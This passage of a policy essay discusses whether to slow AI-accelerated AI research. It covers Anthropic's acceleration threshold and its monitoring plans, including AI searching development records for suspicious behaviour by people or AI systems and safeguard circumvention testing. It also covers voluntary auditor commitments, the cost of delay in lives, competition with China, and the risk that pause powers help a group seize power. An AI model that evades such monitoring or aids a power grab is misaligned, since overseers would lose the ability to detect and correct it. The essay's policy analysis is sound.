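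Doubled progress counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the definition in an earlier version of the policy because readers could have confused the two.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so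 outsiders can't check the decision.

Acting on expectations is sensible, because Anthropic also admitted that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But the actions that Zinner lists are mostly meant to improve monitoring and defence, and none is a pause in AI development. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic tests of alignment. Another goal was to become better than outside testers at finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it achieved this for biological weapons safeguards in October. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not commit to following them alone.

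Anthropic's separate 14-day wait does slow the loop directly, though only briefly.

The US government had obtained broader commitments on 29 September, when AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are also voluntary, and their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that an auditor can see the best evidence but be unable to share it.

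California and New York also passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting requirements either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies have to measure. A company could therefore comply while regulators learned little about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

### What a slowdown would cost

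About ten million people die of cancer each year. If Amodei is right that AI could prevent 95 percent of those deaths, each year's delay in reaching that point would mean about nine and a half million more deaths. Supporters of a slowdown should take this loss of life seriously, because it can't be reversed.

Reducing the risk of extinction could still outweigh that loss. Nine and a half million people are slightly more than 0.1 percent of the world's population, so even counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of human extinction by a little over 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a badly designed delay might not reduce the risk at all. A slowdown in AI research also needn't delay every cure. Larsen and Dean's proposal would leave more computing power for customers, including medical researchers, and many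 treatments would have to wait for clinical trials anyway.

Competition is a more practical obstacle. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down on its own. He also finds that its business plan depends on AI improving AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue this. A company in this position has little reason to slow down before its rivals do, but good reason to support rules that apply to all of them.

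In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States could usefully start slowing down alone. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their answers, and may steal the models or the methods behind them. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This would slow them only somewhat, since they also do their own research. The longer the American slowdown lasted, the more it would depend on an agreement with China.

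Governments could also abuse the power to pause research. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one it favoured. That company would gain a lead it could not have won by competing, and the government would gain a powerful ally. If AI can help a small group seize power, a regulator able to pause research might increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

Legislatures can make such abuse harder by writing the thresholds into law before anyone reaches them and applying them equally to every company, including those working for the military. A court could require the government to justify each pause, and auditors from outside the government could check whether the favoured company had stopped too. In a fast takeoff, however, a regulator might have to act before a court could hear the case. A short emergency pause that ends automatically unless a court or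 legislature extends it would allow a quick response without giving one official lasting control over AI research.
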